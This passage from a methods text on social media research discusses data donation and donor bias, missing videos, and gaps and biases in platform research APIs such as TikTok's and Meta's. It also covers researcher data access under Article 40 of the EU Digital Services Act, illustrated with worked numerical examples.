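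This is convincing for Google's results. Researchers who had data only on visited websites could have blamed Google for a gap at least three times as wide as the one in its results. But the last row isn't a pure measure of choice, because people also reach news sites through links on Facebook and other ranked feeds. The middle row also combines data from two instruments. In 2018 the team used Google's log of people's activity, but Google changed that log before 2020, so the team had to build a replacement that monitored browser tabs.

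The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it missed everything people searched for on their phones. Screenomics, a system described in *Digital Trace Data Collection for Social Media Effects Research*, can cover phones too. It takes a screenshot every five seconds while a device is in use, whatever app is open, so it would catch only 40% of videos that stayed on the screen for two seconds. That matters on TikTok, where Zannettou and colleagues found that people abandoned 24% of videos less than a fifth of the way through. The screenshots also contain private messages from people who never agreed to take part.

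Recording software captures screen contents only from the day somebody installs it, and people may behave differently because they know it is there. A donated file covers months when the donor did not know a researcher would see the data.

### How many people donate

Most people who are asked to donate their data don't end up in the dataset. Yang and colleagues surveyed 1,590 TikTok users in the United States and Europe, then invited all of them to donate.

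| Stage | People | Share of those surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 1,590 | 100% |
| Signed up to donate | 430 | 27% |
| Came back to donate | 187 | 12% |
| Gave a usable file | 107 | 7% |

Of the 187 who came back, 48 had files with fewer than the 90 days of viewing the team required, and 32 had files in the wrong format, for instance because they had asked TikTok for text instead of JSON.

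Willingness can be much higher than this and still produce few donations. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked over 900 German Facebook users for two packages of data. About 80% were willing, but only around a third of those succeeded in donating, or roughly 27% of everyone asked. People who agreed but did not upload a file far outnumbered those who declined, whereas *A Systematic Review on Willingness to Donate Social Media Data* treats low willingness as the main obstacle to the method.

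Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025), in *Can't get enough data?*, report that usually no more than 25% of respondents donate data when asked at the end of a survey. They tested presenting the whole study as a data donation from the start. A higher rate under that design wouldn't necessarily mean more donors. If 1,000 people take an ordinary survey and 250 donate, the rate is 25%. If the new invitation puts off 500 of those people, none of whom would have donated, the rate doubles to 50% but there are still 250 donors.

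Researchers can also pay people for their data. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) reports that people may become more willing to share their X data, even at low prices, if they can sell it through a marketplace. But payment can change who takes part as well as how many, as the African donors to the TikTok study suggest.

### How donors differ

People who agree to donate their data can differ from those who complete the donation. *Opting in but not Donating?* modelled agreeing and completing as separate decisions in a study of Google searches during the 2025 German election. Younger people were more likely to do both. Men and women differed only in willingness to donate, and Green voters were more willing than others. Naming Google in the invitation affected whether people agreed, but not whether they completed the donation.

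Yang and colleagues' figures suggest that intensive users may be more likely to donate their data. Their survey grouped people by how likely they were to be addicted to TikTok, and about 9% of the highest-risk group ended up in the dataset, compared with about 5% of the lowest. The 90-day minimum probably accounts for part of this difference, since it excluded people who opened the app only occasionally.

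Here is what happens if heavy users do donate twice as often. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users. The 200 heavy users see 50 political videos a day and the 800 light users see 10, so the true average is

$$\frac{200 \times 50 + 800 \times 10}{1{,}000} = 18$$

If 20% of the heavy users and 10% of the light users donate, the researcher receives files from 40 heavy users and 80 light ones. Their average is

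$$\frac{40 \times 50 + 80 \times 10}{120} \approx 23.3$$

This is 30% too high, and a larger sample wouldn't help.

Weighting can correct this. Each heavy donor stands for five users and each light donor for ten, so the researcher weights them by 5 and 10 and gets 18 again. The arithmetic is the same as for inverse weighting by exposure, but it uses the probability that a user donates.

To do this, the researcher has to know how many heavy users there are. The company has this figure, but an outsider usually has to rely on what users report, and Yang and colleagues cite research showing that TikTok users tend to overestimate their time on the app. It also helps to know something about the people who refused to donate. Bruns (2026), in *How Representative Are Data Donations?*, reports on a conference talk in which Ernesto de León raised the lack of data on non-participants as a problem with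 these studies. Asking for donations within a survey partly solves this, because the people who refuse have at least answered some questions.

The donors in each group must also be typical of that group. Suppose the heavy users who watch the most politics are the most worried about their privacy and so less likely to donate, and the heavy donors see only 40 political videos a day instead of 50. The weighted estimate is then 16, which is too low, and the donated files would not reveal the error.

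This is a serious risk for material that only a few people see often. NORC's *Data Donation* describes an analysis of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram data in which 10% of users saw about half of all gambling content. In a sample the size of Yang and colleagues', that would be about 11 people. If half of them decided not to upload their files, the estimate for the whole population would drop sharply.

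*Can We Get Rid of Bias?* compares correcting such biases afterwards with preventing them through study design. Prevention seems the better place to start, because some losses have simple causes. Clearer instructions about the format might have saved many of the 32 files that Yang and colleagues had to reject, without requiring any assumptions about the missing people.

### Videos that no longer exist

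Even a perfect sample of donors would leave gaps in the data, because the donated files contain links to videos, some of which have disappeared by the time researchers look them up. Zannettou and colleagues couldn't retrieve information on about 17% of the videos in their files, and Yang and colleagues lost 12%. *SILC* (2026), a paper on video delivery that used the histories of 100 TikTok users, retrieved details for only 2.65 million of 3.9 million videos, a loss of 32%.

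Users delete videos or make their accounts private, and TikTok removes some videos itself, so the missing videos are unlikely to be a random selection. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 videos in a file broke the platform's rules. By the time the researchers look the videos up, 60 of those and 90 of the other 900 have gone, a typical loss of 15%. Of the 850 that remain, 40 broke the rules, so the researchers report 4.7% instead of 10%. Weighting the donors can't correct this. Looking videos up soon after people watch them would help, but donated files cover months of past viewing.

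### Separating taste from ranking

With a person's TikTok history, researchers can divide the person's likes by the number of videos the person saw, which they can't do with public counts. But they can't tell why those videos were in the feed. Suppose 60 of the last 100 videos in somebody's history are about football. The person may love football, and TikTok may have recommended the videos for that reason, or the person may be indifferent but have let a few football videos play early on, which led TikTok to recommend more. The two histories could be identical. Neither would list the candidate videos that TikTok didn't show, or how likely it was to show each video.

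Zannettou and colleagues ran into this problem. Their participants followed about 40 accounts on average on the first day of their records and about 350 after 120 days, yet the share of videos from followed accounts stayed at around 10%. The team suggests that TikTok limits such videos. This is plausible, especially since people watched them to the end less often than other videos (38–42% of the time, against 44–46%), although they also liked them more often. But the share could also have stayed flat because many of the followed accounts rarely posted, or people rarely opened the feed that shows only accounts they follow.

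The team also found that the average number of videos watched per active day rose from 107 to more than 200 after 80 days. Better recommendations or habit could explain the rise. Everyone in the study was still using TikTok when they donated, so the average left out people who had lost interest and quit.

Automated accounts give researchers something to compare donated histories with. Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, took the first 1,000 videos from 220 of the same donors. They counted a video as personalised if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos the user had liked or watched to the end. At least half of the videos usually qualified.

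Some of those matches must have been coincidences. To estimate how many, the team shuffled the videos between users, and about 20% still qualified. They concluded that TikTok had personalised between 30% and 50% of the recommendations. They also ran five bots that watched, skipped, liked and followed according to fixed probabilities, regardless of subject. For the bots, 31% of videos qualified. The difference between the bots and the real users suggests that TikTok was responding to people's consistent interests.

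These comparisons have two weaknesses. The bots ran at least ten months after the donors had watched their videos, so TikTok's system may have changed in between. Shuffling also mixed the feeds of people on different continents. Videos from the same country or in the same language probably share more hashtags, so some of what the team counted as a response to users' interests may have been a response to their location.

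The team's conclusion about what drives personalisation is weaker still. The quarter of users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% in the least personalised quarter. But the definition of a personalised video depended partly on likes. Somebody who likes 140 videos out of 1,000 creates many more chances for a later video to match than somebody who likes 30, even if TikTok doesn't use likes to choose videos. Mosnar and colleagues, who later repeated parts of this work with bots, consider donated records the most natural picture of how people behave, but note that researchers can't use them to run controlled tests of specific scenarios.

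Surveys can provide information that logs don't contain. Yang and colleagues asked whether viewing records could identify addiction, which psychologists define by the harm it does rather than by hours of use. Their survey therefore asked about symptoms such as withdrawal and conflict with other parts of life. In the donated files, the people most likely to be addicted watched for an average of 1 hour 27 minutes a day, compared with 50 minutes for those least likely. They also returned to the app every four to five hours, compared with every nine hours for the least likely group. Yet a model that used such patterns to identify the most likely addicts found only 46% of them. A researcher who used long viewing times to measure addiction would have had a construct validity problem and wouldn't have detected it from the files alone.

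Researchers can combine data donation with an experiment to find out what causes a change. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election. They randomly encouraged some to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and others to follow five non-political ones. Some participants could also earn $20 every two weeks by passing a quiz about the videos. Among participants with this incentive, those who followed the progressive creators ended up about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal on policy than those who followed the non-political ones.

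At the end of the study, the team offered participants $5 for their YouTube history and $5 for their TikTok history. The 1,149 YouTube histories they received showed that people with the quiz incentive had watched an average of six to eight YouTube videos from each assigned creator. This confirmed that the treatment had reached them, without relying on their memory. The TikTok data were much less useful, because only 119 of the 466 files people sent contained any viewing history.

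Random assignment protects the comparison of survey answers, but it doesn't fully protect the donated histories, because only about a third of those who reached the final survey shared their YouTube data. If the quizzes made keen viewers more willing to share their histories, the average of six to eight videos would be too high for the whole group.

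## Data tools that platforms offer researchers

Researchers often look up the posts linked in a donated TikTok history through a research API, an interface that lets approved researchers query some of a platform's data. The company decides which posts the API covers, what information it provides about each one and how many a researcher may request. If those decisions leave out some kinds of post more than others, results will be biased, and the bias is hard to notice because a missing post leaves no trace in the data.

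### From open access to approved access

Twitter was a favourite subject for years, partly because its data were easy to get. Academics could retrieve 10 million tweets a month and search the full archive for free, according to Computing's *Twitter confirms*. WIRED's *Twitter’s $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone* counts more than 17,500 academic papers based on the platform's data between 2020 and early 2023. On 2 February 2023, Twitter announced that free access would end a week later. Hendrix (2023), in *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research*, reports that Musk blamed abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators". The company also needed revenue. Under the new prices, according to Nieman Lab, $100 a month bought 10,000 tweets, a thousandth of the old free allowance, and the large packages cost between $42,000 and $210,000 a month.

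Meta's CrowdTangle tool tracked reactions to public posts. A search for its name on Google Scholar returned 2,740 papers, according to *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024). Meta shut it down on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes a project that monitors Canadian politicians and news outlets. The project's Facebook data start in early 2022 and stop on the day of the shutdown, because its software couldn't work with the closed computing environment of Meta's replacement tool.

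That replacement, the Meta Content Library, improves on CrowdTangle by including view counts, which Meta's *New Tools to Support Independent Research* (2023) describes as a first. Facebook had long complained that CrowdTangle data could be misleading, Nieman Lab reports. The complaint was fair when people used reactions to measure how many users had seen a post. But far fewer people can use the Library. According to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*, tens of thousands had access to CrowdTangle, while Meta had reportedly admitted several hundred researchers to the Library. Journalists can't apply unless they belong to a nonprofit newsroom or work with a research institution.

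TikTok launched its Research API in 2023 for approved researchers in the United States and Europe. It offers the API partly to comply with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to give researchers access to public data.

### Half the American users were missing

Facebook had already tried controlled data sharing with Social Science One, the organisation that later helped set up the 2020 election experiments. The company gave approved academics a dataset of 38 million links that people shared between January 2017 and July 2019. For each link, the dataset showed how many people had viewed, clicked and shared it, broken down by age, gender, country and, for Americans, political leaning. Facebook estimated the leaning from the political pages people followed.

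In August 2021 Facebook published information about its most popular posts. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that it didn't match the researchers' dataset. Facebook then admitted that it had left every American user without a political score, about half of its American users, out of the dataset. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* quotes a spokeswoman who blamed "a technical error". Academics had been using the data for about two years. Smith (2021), in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*, reports that some said they had lost months of work and that doctoral degrees were at risk.

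The users missing from the data had little to do with political pages, so the error could distort any claim about the average American user. Comparisons between conservatives and liberals were safer, because everyone with a political score was included. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner added a note to *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* saying that their results covered only the half of users who had scores.

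In *Cracking Open the News Feed*, Guess, Aslett and colleagues (2021) repeated their whole analysis with the corrected data and found the same patterns, with slightly different numbers. The faulty data had included 77.3% of all shares of news links but only 59.1% of all views, so a count of total views would have been far too low. But the data had included similar proportions of the views of credible news (59.4%) and non-credible news (56.7%), so the ratio of credible to non-credible views had been only about 5% too high.

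The error had a larger effect on clicks. In *Research note*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021) calculated from the faulty data that 10% of clicks on links in December 2018 went to fake news sites. The *Addendum to* that note (2022) lowered the figure to 7%. Facebook's mistake had therefore made the company look worse, which is some evidence against one researcher's fear that it was deliberately undermining their work. The same mistake had slightly lowered the apparent share of views that went to non-credible news, so researchers could not have corrected for it by assuming that it biased both measures in the same direction.

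### Why a huge dataset can still be wrong

Even the corrected 7% was nearly three times too high. Allen and colleagues compared it with a representative panel of Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen had recorded. In that panel, only 2.5% of the clicks from Facebook went to fake news.

The cause was a privacy rule under which Facebook included a link in its dataset only if about 100 different users had shared it publicly. People share fake news publicly much more often than, say, a shopping page they reached through an advertisement. Allen and colleagues checked how many of 1,000 links from the Nielsen panel were in Facebook's dataset.

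| | True share of clicks | Share of links that Facebook included | True share × inclusion | Share that a researcher would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 84% | 2.1 | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 50% | 12.0 | 39% |
| Not news | 74% | 23% | 17.0 | 55% |

The third column adds up to 31.1, and 2.1 / 31.1 is about 7%. In general, if $q_k$ is the true share of category $k$ and $s_k$ is the probability that the dataset includes it, the researcher sees

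$$\hat{q}_k = \frac{q_k s_k}{\sum_j q_j s_j}$$

The dataset's size doesn't appear in this formula. Facebook's dataset had more than 10 trillion cells, but a random sample of 10,000 clicks would usually have given an answer within 0.3 percentage points of the true 2.5%. The amount of missing data doesn't matter by itself either, because the shares would have been correct if the rule had removed 69% of every category.

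A researcher who knows the inclusion rates can divide by them, as with inverse weighting for exposure. But Allen and colleagues could calculate these rates only because they had Nielsen's data. The rates also vary by country, because a fake story in India can reach 100 shares much more easily than one in a small country. Comparing the two would give a biased result even if their people had identical habits.

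Feed ranking can also change the rates over time. Suppose 1,000 links each get 90 public shares, so none enters the dataset. Facebook then changes its ranking, and each link gets 108 instead. The links get only 18,000 more shares, but the dataset's total jumps from zero to 108,000. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* reports signs of this in 46 countries between 2017 and 2021. Monthly totals rose and fell almost in step in countries with very different news, and most of the apparent surge at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic was part of a rise that had begun in mid-2019. The paper attributes this to changes in ranking, partly on the basis of leaked Facebook documents. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company can test it directly.

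### What the current tools return

The documented gaps in TikTok's Research API are creators under 18, videos from Canada and videos less than about 48 hours old. An early test, *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024), requested more than a million videos and received 577,517. TikTok's documentation attributes such shortfalls to videos that users have deleted or made private.

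Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, checked this explanation with about 260,000 videos from donated histories. The API initially returned nothing for 70,239 of them. The team looked for these on TikTok and found that only about 36% were deleted or private. Some of the others turned up on a second attempt, because a single deleted video in a batch of 100 requests could make the API drop public videos from that batch. Requesting videos one at a time solved that problem, but TikTok allowed only 1,000 requests a day, so going through the remaining 32,000 videos twice would take about 64 days.

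About one in eight of the original videos was public but unavailable through the API. Many of these were advertisements or came from Canada, but Entrena-Serrano and colleagues could not explain nearly half of the gaps. The unavailable videos included some by Taylor Swift and one by TikTok's chief executive about a possible US ban, which had more than 30 million views. The API gives no reason when it fails to return a video, and they noticed the gaps only because they had started with a list of links. Someone who searched for a hashtag would have received an incomplete set of videos with no sign that anything was missing.

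Meta's Library has changed so often that the date of a search can affect its result. According to Meta's changelog, an unverified personal Instagram account needed 50,000 followers to be included in January 2024, 25,000 from April, 1,000 from November and 100 from November 2025. A researcher who repeated a search after one of these changes could find more posts even if people had not changed what they posted. In November 2024 Meta also changed the default order of results from newest first to most viewed first. A program that always took the first 1,000 results would have switched from collecting recent posts to collecting popular ones. Since late 2025, researchers have been able to save a snapshot of their data, which should make analyses easier to reproduce.

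According to Meta's *Data dictionary*, Facebook counts a view when a post is fully visible or fills half the height of the screen for a quarter of a second. Many recorded views are therefore of posts that people scrolled past. Posts with fewer than 100 views show no count, and researchers who leave them out will overestimate the average.

### Two recorded feeds and the matching data

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured how much of what users see is available through these tools. They ran one sock puppet account on TikTok's For You feed and one on Instagram's Explore feed during the 2024 US and 2025 German election campaigns. Both accounts followed political accounts and liked posts that a language model had classified as relevant. In more than 200 hours of scrolling, the team saved over 4,000 posts and all the data the platforms sent to the browser.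 Between March and June 2025, they searched for the same posts in the research tools.

TikTok's API accepts the identification number in a video's web address, so videos were easy to match to its records. The Meta Content Library gives posts new numbers, so Bekavac and Mayer had to search for Instagram posts by account, caption and date. They checked by hand the 79 posts that had no caption and the 35 that shared a caption with another post. They conclude that researchers could get about 75% of the TikTok posts and about 50% of the Instagram posts.

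Scope narrowing means excluding whole categories of content, such as posts from small accounts, livestreams, or anything that disappears before a researcher requests it. On TikTok, 82.3% of the recorded posts were still online on 17 February 2025 and 76.7% on 4 March. By the later date, 53.6% of the political posts remained, compared with 79.2% of the others. The political share fell from 9.7% of the recorded feed to 6.8% of the posts still online, so a researcher who collected the posts in March would have underestimated it by about 30%.

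Even when researchers can get a post, metadata stripping removes some of the information about it. In July 2023, another team found 186 fields in the data behind TikTok's website and 32 in its API, a loss of 83%. For one Instagram post, Bekavac and Mayer counted 236 fields in the browser and 100 in the Library's API. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields record whether Instagram had reviewed the post, limited its distribution or detected AI-generated content. Without them, a researcher can't tell whether a post got few views because it bored people or because Instagram limited its distribution. These counts are a poor measure of how much useful information researchers lose, because they treat every field equally, including any that would be useless for research, and the Instagram figures come from a single post.

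Platforms limit how much data researchers can request and what they can do with it. Meta allows 1,000 queries and 500,000 comments a week. The most discussed post in the recorded feeds had about 3.2 million comments, more than six weeks' allowance. TikTok allows 1,000 requests and 100,000 records a day. An hour of scrolling went through 200–300 posts, so the record limit could in principle cover an hour a day for about 400 users. But if researchers have to request videos one at a time, as Entrena-Serrano and colleagues did, the request limit reduces this to about four users.

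The two headline figures for missing posts may overstate how much public content the companies withheld. By 4 March, 23.3% of the TikTok posts were no longer on the platform, which is nearly all of the missing quarter. TikTok's API may therefore have returned almost everything that was still public. Part of the loss came from the delay before the search, and a team that queried within days would probably have missed fewer posts.

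The Instagram figure of "half" matches the 49.35% of posts that came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, but Meta had lowered the threshold to 1,000 before Bekavac and Mayer ran their queries. Meta's changelog applies these thresholds to personal accounts and lists business and creator accounts separately. The 25,000 limit lasted longer for downloads, so "half" better describes the share of posts researchers couldn't download than the share they couldn't see. In the recorded feed, 11.45% of posts came from accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers and 2.47% from accounts with fewer than 100, so the current rule would exclude very little.

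The study also used only two accounts, both based in Switzerland and focused on politics. Even atypical accounts can show that a particular post was missing, but the percentages depend on which posts those accounts saw. TikTok's age rule would exclude far more of a feed full of teenagers' videos than the 0.64% it excluded in this study.

### Privacy, security and cost

Privacy is the companies' strongest reason for withholding data. Facebook's 100-share rule kept researchers from seeing links to family photo albums or personal payment pages that people had sent to a few friends. But Facebook also added random noise to the counts, which hides individuals and largely cancels out in large totals. Allen and colleagues suggest relying on this noise alone, or naming only the website for rarely shared links. Either method would keep clicks on those links in the totals.

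To protect privacy, Meta and TikTok also require researchers to erase their copies of posts that have since become unavailable. This helps people who regret what they wrote, but it also erases the evidence of what a platform took down. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined deleted Facebook posts that had drawn more than 10.8 million reactions, shares and comments. This was possible only because other researchers had saved CrowdTangle data before the posts disappeared. Platforms could let researchers keep the date, subject and view count of a deleted post without its text or author.

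Protecting children is a good reason to restrict data about them, but TikTok can do this without excluding all content by minors. Its separate computing environment for non-academic researchers allows aggregate analysis of that content. Privacy can't explain why the API withholds advertisements or the chief executive's video. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues sent TikTok examples, but the company had given no public explanation when they published.

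Security is a reasonable argument for making researchers work in a closed environment, especially after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. But a secure environment should let a company share more sensitive data than it could release openly. Meta's Library instead leaves out labels that Instagram already sends to ordinary users' browsers, where spammers could read them.

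Cost can justify limiting how much data researchers take, but not giving them a biased selection, since a random sample is cheap to supply and would give better estimates than a much larger set of popular posts. Twitter used to offer researchers a random 10% of all tweets at low cost. Charges can also influence where researchers work. They can use Meta's API either in Meta's own environment, which is free, or in the SOMAR archive's secure environment, for which SOMAR's *FAQ* announces fees from January 2026.

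Researchers found the gaps in these tools by comparing the tools' data with Facebook's public list of popular posts, Nielsen's panel, donated histories or recorded feeds. TikTok's and Meta's current terms make such checks difficult because they prohibit automated collection outside the official tools and restrict combining the platforms' data with data from elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that their audit conflicted with these terms and argue that nobody could test the tools' completeness without doing the same.

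## Researcher access required by law

Companies decide what data their research tools include. In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) limits this control by giving researchers a right to data from the largest online services, including internal records that the tools leave out. Researchers have had the right to public data since 2023, and the European Commission has fined X for failing to respect it. Researchers have been able to apply for internal data only since October 2025, and there is no public sign that anyone has obtained any.

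Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as "very large", which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of its population. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists them, including Meta, X, Google and TikTok as well as shops such as Temu and Zalando. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations in court, lost, and have appealed.

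In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, which brought the total to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that the three services have until the end of December 2026 to comply with the extra rules. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web and the DSA has no category for very large AI services. That classification could lead to disputes over conversations in which the chatbot didn't search the web.

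### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible on a service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company, which may give them access through a research API or a content library. Applicants don't have to work at a university and can include nonprofit groups, but they must all be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data.

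Article 40(4) covers data that the company holds but doesn't publish. A national regulator, known as a Digital Services Coordinator, vets the researchers and then requires the company to give them access. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the final decision. For most of the very large services, that is Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator.

Both provisions are for research on "systemic risks" in the EU. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. Under Article 40(4), researchers may also study whether a company's measures against such risks work. A study of hostile posts before an election would probably qualify, but a study of how people choose their friends might not, even though feed ranking distorts both kinds of data.

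### How a request for non-public data works

1. The researchers apply through an EU website. They can send the application to the regulator in their own country, which gives a preliminary opinion and forwards it, or directly to the regulator in the company's country.
2. The regulator applies seven tests, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* summarises. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must be able to keep the data secure and confidential. The data and the period of access must be necessary for the research and proportionate to its purpose. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or measures against them, and the researchers must promise to publish their results free of charge.
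3. Within 80 working days, the regulator either sends the company a "reasoned request" or tells the researchers why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons. The request sets the start and end dates of access, along with the technical and legal conditions.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, and it can do so on only two grounds. One is that it doesn't have access to the data. The other is that sharing the data would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days.
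5. If the company disagrees with that decision, it has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator can refuse to take part. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days to choose a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to 40 more. If it fails, the regulator's decision stands.

The time limits in these steps add up to 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, so a researcher could wait nearly eight months for data, even without extensions or a lawsuit. A platform may change its ranking formula several times in that period. The delay matters less for a study of past events, if the company still has the records.

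The 80-day limit, the website and the mediation rules come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act. It sets out how Article 40(4) works in practice. It also requires companies to publish catalogues of their data, though researchers can request data that isn't listed. Companies must supply the documentation researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs.

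The act also addresses restrictions familiar from the platforms' own research tools. A company can't hinder vetted researchers' work by making them delete or refresh their data, or by stopping them from using standard analysis software, unless the regulator has included that condition in the request. Researchers may also ask for data available elsewhere if they can show that the other source is unreliable, so published evidence of gaps in a research API could help an application.

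The act's preamble gives examples of what researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and engaged with, data used to personalise recommendations, A/B test results and changelogs of moderation systems. It also states that commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, but may justify stricter security. A preamble helps regulators and courts interpret the law but creates no duties of its own, so companies can still dispute particular items.

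### The first applications

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe one of the first attempts to get such access. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar wanted to study whether hidden influencer marketing and political livestreams on TikTok had unfairly amplified candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's API didn't reliably supply, and for internal data such as reported content and the guidelines TikTok uses to enforce its rules.

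The research team applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the website opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven tests. The researchers worked full time at two universities, but their documents weren't in English or Irish, so they hadn't proved they were eligible. They also hadn't said enough about their independence, their security measures, why they needed the data and time frames they requested, or how they would publish results without exposing personal data.

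Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had prepared the application like a bid for research funding, but it was a legal procedure under Irish law that a court could later examine. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. The advice is sensible but favours universities with such staff to spare. The team also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance, so later applicants should be able to avoid some of these mistakes.

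Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). On 16 September, more than 80 working days later, Bruns (2026) reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, had told a conference that regulators had not approved any applications. The regulators had presumably rejected those 49, taken extra time or sent them back for more work. Bruns writes that applications go through several rounds of questions before regulators consider approving them.

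No approval had yet been publicly reported by 5 December 2026. As late as 30 October, Hunsky (2026) announced in *AKOS* that the Slovenian regulator would hold an event on 2 December to explain to researchers their options for access.

### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission has mainly enforced the right to public data. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* explains that the fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and its inadequate record of advertisements.

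The Commission found that X had used restrictive eligibility rules, delayed application reviews and set tight quotas. It also objected to X blocking independent access, including scraping (the automated copying of web pages). Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that under this decision, platforms can't use prices to restrict research, reject people for their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract. Protecting scraping could help researchers as much as better official tools would, because it lets them check those tools independently.

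On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for complying with the decision. X has six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026), so the deadline is in mid-January 2027.

The Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in October 2025. It said their procedures and tools for requesting public data might be burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data (SCL, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission decides whether they broke the law.

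Thirteen months later, the Commission made promises by Meta legally binding. The measures in the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* cover how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, but don't address the complaint about researchers. The Commission doesn't appear to have made a final decision on researcher access at either company.

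Approval rates alone don't show whether companies comply, because a company could approve every application and still give researchers a badly biased sample. A conference report on snurb.info says that X rejected about three-quarters of applications for public data, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. This suggests that X was stricter, unless its applicants were less qualified. But the API that TikTok opened to approved applicants had large unexplained gaps.

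### The law doesn't define "data"

Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", although Article 40 is about access to it. They define only *personal* data, using the GDPR's definition. Annabell argues that this lets companies interpret the word to suit themselves, usually as numerical, anonymised datasets they have already compiled.

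Annabell analysed the legal texts, the companies' data catalogues and ten comments on a draft of the delegated act. Amazon and Booking.com wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that companies shouldn't have to create new data, such as by building new logging systems. The catalogues also differ. Meta and Google link to existing datasets and APIs, whereas Zalando lists A/B tests and documents about moderation.

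The legal definition of data can determine whether a study is possible. Suppose a platform's records show that a group of 1,000 teenagers viewed posts about self-harm 10,000 times in a month. If the company supplies only this total, a researcher can't tell whether every teenager viewed ten posts or 100 of them viewed 100 each, which would be far more worrying. A researcher who wants to know why the posts stayed up may also need the company's written instructions to its moderators, which a narrow definition would exclude.

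Companies may not get a narrow meaning of the term, though Annabell is right that they have an interest in one. The delegated act's examples include individual histories, and companies' catalogues don't limit what researchers can request. The term is still undefined, so a broad reading is also possible. Regulators will have to settle the question case by case, and they can't start until they send out some requests.

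### What access could and couldn't solve

Logs of what each user was shown would fill the largest gap in most studies of platforms, and a random sample of all users would avoid the bias of relying on volunteers to donate their data.

The logs might still lack the exposure probabilities that researchers need to correct for the ranker's choices. Article 40(4) gives access to data that a company holds, and a company can object that it never recorded these probabilities. If regulators accept Meta's argument about new data, they can't make a company start recording them.

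A dated list of ranking changes would be less sensitive and perhaps almost as useful. It would have shown when Facebook's 2020 emergency measures affected the control group in Meta's experiments, and whether the later drops in reactions to news coincided with ranking changes.

Internal test results are the only examples on the preamble's list that can directly establish causes, because companies often assign features to users at random. But companies usually measure outcomes that matter to the business, such as time spent, and may never have asked users about their politics or mood. Researchers should request every test of a given kind, not just the interesting ones, because some tests of harmless features will look significant by chance.

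Logs without random assignment are still subject to confounding, however complete they are. Suppose a platform has 1,000 angry users, who rate the other party at 30 out of 100, and 1,000 calm users, who rate it at 50. The ranker gives a hostile feed to 800 of the angry users and 200 of the calm ones, and the feed has no effect on anyone. The average ratings are then

$$\frac{800 \times 30 + 200 \times 50}{1{,}000} = 34 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{200 \times 30 + 800 \times 50}{1{,}000} = 46$$

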